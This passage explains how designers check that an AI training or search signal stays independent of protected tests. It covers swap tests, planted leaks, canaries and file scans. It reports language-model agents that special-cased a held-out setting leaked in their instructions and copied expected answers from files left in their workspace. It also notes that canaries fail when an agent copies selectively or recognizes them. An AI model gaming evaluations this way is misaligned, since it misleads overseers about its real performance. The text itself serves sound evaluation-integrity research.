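Gallego's search experiments show the effect of selecting programs on a very small test, with no attacker and no instruction to exploit the test. Three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, tried to speed up programs for scientific and cryptographic calculations. For each task, the loop measured each new program on a few settings, usually three, and kept it if the score rose. After 10 to 15 rounds, the final program ran once on a held-out setting, such as a different problem size.

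In 53 runs, the final program was at least 5% faster on the measured settings. In 16 of those, or 30%, the gain didn't transfer to the held-out setting:

| Reason | Runs |
|---|---|
| Special tuning for the measured settings | 9 |
| A method suited to the measured sizes or data | 3 |
| Wrong results on the held-out setting | 2 |
| No room for improvement on the held-out setting | 2 |

The last two are harmless, so 14 of the 53 gains, about 26%, were misleading. One program became 8.14 times faster on the measured settings but ran at 0.90 times its original speed on the held-out one. Another became 36.5 times faster and then gave wrong answers.

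The loop released detailed measurements after each round, up to 1,920 bits over ten rounds by Gallego's count. Guaranteeing that the scores were accurate to within a tenth of their range would have taken about 67,000 settings, or 530 if the loop had released only one bit per round. The held-out result avoids this problem because it came after the search, but it is a narrow test because it covers only one setting.

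The held-out setting leaked in a different way, because the instructions for three tasks mistakenly revealed it. Some of the winning programs contained a special case for exactly that setting, and they passed the final test because the models had read what would be on it. The feedback-bits bound doesn't cover this, since it assumes the agent knows nothing about the test items except what the results reveal.

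Gallego ran the three tasks again with all three models, once with the original instructions and once without the disclosures. Four of the nine winning programs specialized in the held-out setting when the instructions disclosed it, and all four specializations disappeared when they didn't. The pass rate hardly changed, from seven of nine with the disclosures to eight of nine without them, because most of the programs worked well on the held-out setting anyway. But in one case the disclosure had hidden a failure. GPT-5.5's program for a cryptographic transform ran at 2.31 times the original speed on the held-out setting with the disclosure, and at 0.68 times without it.

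These experiments used one type of chip and one run per combination of model and task, so the rates are imprecise. When Gallego repeated three of the runs, one of the original gains didn't recur at all.

Even without the disclosures, GPT-5.5 prepared for the right held-out setting in one run, because that setting was a standard size that the model could know from public sources. Gallego proves that programs gain little from naming settings in advance if designers draw the held-out one from a large enough range, with no value especially likely. A program can still rely on general features of the measured data, such as how evenly the values are spread.

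## How separation is checked in practice

Limiting the released scores would not have prevented the leak in Gallego's instructions, because the held-out setting never passed through a score. Designers who want to show that a drive is independent of their test also have to look for leaks that don't pass through scores. They can trace the drive's inputs, swap the test for another, plant a leak, log every result they release, and keep one test unused until the end. In 2026 researchers published trials of several such checks, some of which missed leaks the researchers had planted.

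### Tracing the drive's inputs

To trace a drive's inputs, designers work backwards from its formula. They list each quantity in it, then whatever they computed that quantity from, until they reach raw data or a person's decision. For the regional measure that Oudeyer and colleagues gave their robot, the list would start with two averages of past errors. Those errors come from the robot's observations and the predictor, which learned from earlier observations. The designers chose k, the offset between the two averages, so the trace continues into their records of how they chose it.

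Computer security has an exact definition of what the trace should establish. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference for systems whose users have different levels of access. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands would leave everything the second group sees unchanged. In training, the contents of the protected test take the place of the first group's commands, and the record of the drive takes the place of what the second group sees. The condition becomes

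D(x, s) = D(x, s′) for every x, s and s′

Here x is everything that training may use, such as the code, the starting state, the source of the stream and the random seeds. The protected test could contain s or s′, and D(x, s) is the full list of rewards, r_1 to r_T, when the test contains s.

The condition fails if changing the test alters any reward, even in the tenth decimal place, or if a single verdict from a gate alters which update the agent keeps. Designers who use a gate can relax the condition so that the records have to match only for tests that would produce the same verdicts throughout. Security researchers call a permitted exception like this declassification. The relaxed condition rules out influence by other routes, but designers still have to count the information in the verdicts.

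If the trace is complete and no chain leads from the test to the drive, the condition holds for every possible test, which no finite number of experiments could show. A chain can be harmless, for example if a program opens the test file only to count the items and every version of the file has 512 items. The check covers only recorded links, so it may miss the influence of a designer who remembers last month's scores while choosing k.

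Tracing inputs is easier if the agent can use only approved ones. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) built a system in which a language model composes stock-trading strategies from a fixed list of features. The software rejects any feature that isn't on the list, so the model can't use future prices, even by accident. This protection fails if someone mistakenly approves a feature that reveals future prices.

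### Swapping the test

Designers can also test noninterference by experiment. They save the code, the starting state and the random seeds, train the agent, and record every reward. They then replace the protected test with a different one in the same format, train again from the same starting point, and compare the two records. Any difference shows that the test affected the drive.

Suppose an agent follows a fixed practice schedule, and its loss on its own exercises falls from 1.5 to 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 over three steps. On test A, its loss goes from 2.3 to 2.2, 2.2 and 2.0. On test B, it goes from 2.3 to 2.3, 2.4 and 2.1. The table gives the records for three possible arrangements:

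| Arrangement | Rewards with test A | Rewards with test B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in own loss | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Fall in own loss plus a tenth of the fall in test loss | 0.31, 0.20, 0.12 | 0.30, 0.19, 0.13 |
| Fall in own loss, with a gate that undoes any update that raises test loss | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 |

The first arrangement passes, and the second fails because its formula uses the test loss. The third arrangement has the same formula as the first, but with test B the gate undoes the second update. The third step then starts with the learner's own loss at 1.2 and, in this example, reduces it to 1.05. Swapping the test therefore reveals an effect that can't be seen from the formula alone.

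The check could easily have missed that effect. If the loss on test B had never risen, the gate would have kept every update in both runs, and the records would have matched. Designers should therefore try several replacement tests that differ sharply from the original, for example by giving the same questions different correct answers. Even then, matching records are evidence only about the tests tried.

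The comparison also requires that two runs with the same test produce the same record, which designers should confirm first. This repeatability is feasible for small models. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) repeated a training experiment and reproduced its earlier results to four decimal places. Repeatability is harder to achieve with a commercial language model. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) ran their agents on Claude Opus 5 without setting a random seed, so two runs could differ even with the same test. With agents like these, designers would have to compare averages over many runs, which can hide a small effect.

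The swap test misses anything that happened before the runs began. Suppose the designers tried fifty values of k last month and kept the one whose agent scored best on test A. Both runs now use that value, so the records match even though k was tuned to A. To detect this, the designers would have to repeat the tuning with test B as well, which they can do exactly only if a program, rather than a person, did the tuning.

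Swapping one test for another doesn't reveal whether the training data overlaps with the original test. If twenty questions from test A are in the agent's practice bank, they stay there when the designers switch to test B. The agent earns the same rewards in both runs, even though some of those rewards are for learning the answers to A, so designers have to search the bank for test questions directly.

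The swap test doesn't detect circularity by influence either, because a recommender can change its users' opinions in the same way in both runs, whichever survey the designers plan to give them.

### Planting a leak

When a check finds no leak, designers need to know whether it could have found one. They can test this by planting a leak and running the check again.

Gencay planted a feature that revealed each stock's return for the next day. Trading strategies are usually scored by their Sharpe ratio, which compares the average return with how much the returns vary. From 2017 to 2021, the period Gencay used to design strategies, a strategy using this feature had a ratio of 34.7, compared with 0.98 for a fund tracking the largest US companies. Gencay then applied the Deflated Sharpe Ratio, a statistical correction that estimates the probability that a strategy is better than the luckiest of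 many worthless ones. The leaky strategy passed with the highest possible value, 1.00.

The correction failed because it adjusts for luck, and the leaky strategy's high ratio came from a feature that revealed the future. Testing on the years 2022 to 2025, which Gencay had kept separate, didn't expose the leak either, because the feature revealed the future in those years too. The strategy's ratio there was even higher, at 51.5. Only barring the feature removed the problem. Gencay chose an extreme leak to show what statistics alone can miss. Anyone who saw a ratio of 35 would suspect a mistake, but a leak that raised the ratio from 0.7 to 1.2 would be much harder to notice.

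Opoku and Banahene's CleanScore checks whether a model has trained on the test questions, which is another way separation can fail. It compares a model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on new versions that have the same answers. If the model does better on the published wording, it may have seen those questions before.

To test the audit, Opoku and Banahene trained a small model on 100 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, along with the text of the correct answers. Compared with questions they hadn't leaked, the model's accuracy rose by 49 points on the published versions and 51 points on the rewritten ones. The audit is based on the difference between these two gains, which was −2 points, so it detected nothing. The rewrites had changed the question but kept the answer options word for word, so a model that had memorized the right option could recognize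 it in both versions. When they reworded the options as well, the leak still raised accuracy by 24 points.

An earlier attempt to plant a leak had failed because the leaked records ended with the letter of the right answer, while the scoring program ranked the text of the options and never showed the letters. The training loss fell as usual, but accuracy on the leaked questions dropped by 22 points relative to the others. Opoku and Banahene had decided in advance that a planted leak had to raise accuracy by at least 5 points to count, so they didn't mistake this for a result about the audit. They had also said they would run no more ARC studies after this one, but they disclose that they broke this rule on the grounds that the fault was in the planted leak.

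Researchers leaked questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to four small models and trained each one four times. The leak raised accuracy by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. They estimated that about 76% of the effect (interval 50% to 113%) did not show up in the audit, which compares accuracy on the two wordings. In one model, the leak raised accuracy by 18 points, but the gap between the wordings pointed in the wrong direction.

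These models were small and the leaks were concentrated, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But they make the main audit, which found no sign of leakage in five open models, much less reassuring. The audit's rule for declaring a leak was also very cautious. In simulations where the published wording added ten points to a model's score, the rule declared a leak in only 5% of audits on GSM8K and 11% on ARC. When the wording gave no advantage, it declared one in at most 0.4%.

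### Alarm rates

An audit can also look for signs of a leak in what an agent remembers. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to see where an object should go, wait, and place it from memory. They planted a leak by slightly raising or lowering the object during the wait, depending on the right answer, so the robot could read the answer from the object's height instead of remembering it. With a shift of 8 millimetres, its success rate was 0.96, compared with 0.59 without a leak. A designer who watched only the success rate would have concluded that the robot had learned more.

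Before the experiment, Li and colleagues chose a warning sign for this leak. Remembering which of two places is right takes one bit of memory, so they decided to flag any robot that placed the object correctly with less than 0.9 bits stored. The rule flagged only one of the 96 runs, although 80 contained a leak. It failed because the robots had filled their memory with other information.

After seeing the results, they tried another rule. It flagged robots that placed the object correctly but failed a broader test of whether their memory held what the task required. The table gives the share of correct robots that it flagged:

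| Runs | Correct robots flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 mm leak | 0 of 7 |
| 2 mm leak | 11 of 15 |
| 4 mm leak | 8 of 14 |
| 8 mm leak | 13 of 16 |
| Clean runs, ordinary training | 9 of 166 |
| Clean runs, all training methods | 51 of 627 |

Li and colleagues describe these figures as "empirical alarm rates, not a leakage certificate". Most of the false alarms came from robots that had retained the placement but lost the ability to grasp the object, which is a real fault but not a leak. They also wrote the rule after looking at the leaky runs, so it may work less well on new ones.

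Across the three larger leaks, the rule caught 71% of the correct robots that relied on a leak, and it wrongly flagged about 8% of clean ones. Even if those rates held, an alarm would be weak evidence where leaks are rare. If 5% of the correct robots in a project relied on a leak, roughly two-thirds of the rule's alarms would be false.

### Auditing a reward before training

An audit before training can show where a reward is likely to go wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied language models that earn a reward when their programs pass a set of tests. The tests were sometimes too weak to catch a wrong program. "Leaky" here means that wrong programs can earn the reward, whether or not information about a protected test has escaped.

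Each programming task had an original set of tests, averaging about three, and a larger set, averaging about 105. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model. Among the programs that passed the original tests, the share that failed the larger set was the task's leakiness. Zhang then trained the model on the original tests and measured the share of its rewards that went to programs that failed the larger set.

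Zhang registered the main analysis before the data existed. The Spearman correlation between the two measures' rankings of the tasks was 0.80, where 1 means identical order. It was 0.81 and 0.70 in two other model families. On tasks that the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. This is strong evidence that an audit that needs few resources can find a reward's weak spots in advance.

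The rate at which weak tests accept wrong programs doesn't show how much harm training on those tests will do. Zhang trained a second copy of each model on the larger set of tests, and it ended only 0.20 points ahead on held-out tasks, although the copy trained on the weak tests collected 8.37 points more reward. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so larger models or longer training might lead to more harm. The rate of wrong programs didn't grow during training, and samples from the untrained models already contained many of the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that training had probably selected existing mistakes instead of teaching the models to exploit the tests.

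The audit is unreliable for tasks that the untrained model rarely solves. If only one of 16 programs passes the original tests and it also passes the larger set, the measured leakiness is zero, but the true figure could be as high as 98%. The larger set's rejections are also unreliable. Zhang examined the 2,821 rewarded programs that the larger set had rejected in the main experiment and found that only about 48% were verifiably wrong. Many of the others had run into faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

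### Logging every release

A log should record each result that leaves the test, who or what received it, and which decision followed. Designers can then work out how much information has left the test and how many candidates they compared before choosing one. They need those numbers to apply statistical corrections for selection.

Gencay's system keeps such a log automatically, because every strategy has to pass through the same evaluation program. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies, and the best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in the design years. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio compares this with the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

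threshold = √V × [(1 − g) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + g Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

V is the variance of the ratios among the strategies tried, g is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The log contained 102 evaluations, which put the threshold at 1.21. The strategy's corrected score was 0.86, below the 0.95 needed to pass. In the held-out years the strategy's ratio fell to 0.18, while holding all the stocks gave 0.60.

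An incomplete log could have reversed the result. If it had contained only 10 evaluations with the same variance, the threshold would have been about 0.75 and the corrected score about 0.98, so the same strategy would have passed.

A log of officially released scores doesn't show whether a learner got evaluation information another way, such as from files left in its workspace. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports that agents reviewing contracts found files from earlier evaluations in their workspace and copied the expected answers. They scored 47 out of 47. The same agent scored 68.1% in a clean workspace without tools.

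The copying was discovered because the agents gave the same answer as a faulty reference answer, which treated a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation. No honest review would reach that conclusion. Wahi now plants such questions and calls them canaries. A perfect score then indicates that the answers leaked, even if nobody knows how. The method fails if an agent copies only some of the answers, or recognizes the canary and deliberately avoids the planted answer.

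### Keeping one test unused

As a last check, designers score the learner once on an untouched test, after every decision is final. This shows whether the training has adapted to the panel that guided it.

The final test can't show whether the drive was independent. An agent that trained directly on audit scores may still have learned something real and may do well on new items too. The test also can't detect a leak that affects the new items in the same way, as Gencay's planted feature did.

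If the agent can change what the test measures, designers also need a comparison that its actions haven't affected. For a recommender, they could give the same survey to its users and to similar people who never saw its suggestions. Comparing the answers would detect a change in the users' opinions, unless the two groups influence each other.

### Three working arrangements

Few projects use all of these checks, but some combine several. In Wahi's system, PROCTOR, one language model diagnoses an agent's mistakes, another proposes changes to its instructions, and a third reviews those changes. None of the three has tools or sees the held-out cases. A coordinating program splits the cases once and extracts only the pass rate from the held-out part after each round.

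On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain amounts to two cases, and repeating an unchanged evaluation typically moved the result by up to one. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence, and the improvement may well be real, but two cases are too few to establish it. Most of the other held-out sets had between four and eight cases, and Wahi treats their scores only as warnings of gross failure.

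Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, used three controls for a model that judges whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. Its verdicts can serve as a reward for training other agents. The controls match the three places where benchmark answers could have entered:

- **Training data.** None of the task goals in the judge's training data appear in the benchmarks or in the environments used for reinforcement learning.
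- **Instructions.** An automated search improved the judge's instructions by scoring them on separate examples and never on benchmark answers.
- **Final score.** A small statistical model converts seven ratings into one score. Wan and colleagues fitted it on all three benchmarks, then measured how much this had helped by refitting it without the cases they were scoring.

Refitting changed the results on the three benchmarks by −0.7, +1.6 and −0.5 points, so the leak in the last step was small. Refitting is a good way to handle a known leak because it measures whether the leak matters, but here it covers only that step. When the judge's score served as a reward, Wan and colleagues fitted the conversion on about 1,000 attempts labelled with the environments' own rules, which later measured the trained agents' success. In one setting they repeated the training with a conversion that hadn't used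 those attempts, and the agent still did better than one trained on the rules directly.

Liang and colleagues studied coding agents that improved a program over 15 sessions. Before each experiment, three scripts scanned the starting files for material that could give away the answers:

- identifiers of held-out cases
- names of winning methods and tuned parameter values
- descriptions or code that could reconstruct the held-out set
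- precise numbers from answer keys

The held-out cases stayed outside the agent's workspace, and a separate program scored the saved versions only after the run. The main result was the score of the last version rather than the best of the fifteen, so held-out scores weren't used to choose which version to report.

A scan like this could have caught the disclosures in Gallego's instructions if someone had included the held-out setting in the search terms. It can't detect hints worded in ways nobody anticipated, or information the model already contains. One task came from a public 2024 programming contest whose first-place contestant had published an account of the winning solution. The agents could also search the web, although Liang and colleagues found no recorded searches in the main runs.

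The table matches each check to the routes it covers:

| Check | Route covered | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing inputs | Reading, and selection that designers recorded | Links that nobody wrote down |
| Swap test | Reading, and selection during the run | Past tuning, overlap with training data, influence, and tests nobody tried |
| Planted leak | The route that the plant uses | Leaks of another kind or size |
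| Rewritten questions | Memorized wording | Memorized answers that still work after rewriting |
| Audit of the reward before training | Tasks where wrong answers earn reward | The harm to final results, and tasks the model rarely solves |
| Log of releases | Selection through official results | Results that people remember or agents find in files |
| Canaries | Copied answers, by any route | Selective copying |
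| Scan of starting files | Answers and hints in the workspace | Unexpected wording, and what the model already knows |
| Unused final test | Adaptation to earlier test items | Leaks that also affect the final test |
| Unaffected comparison group | Influence | Effects that spread to the comparison group |
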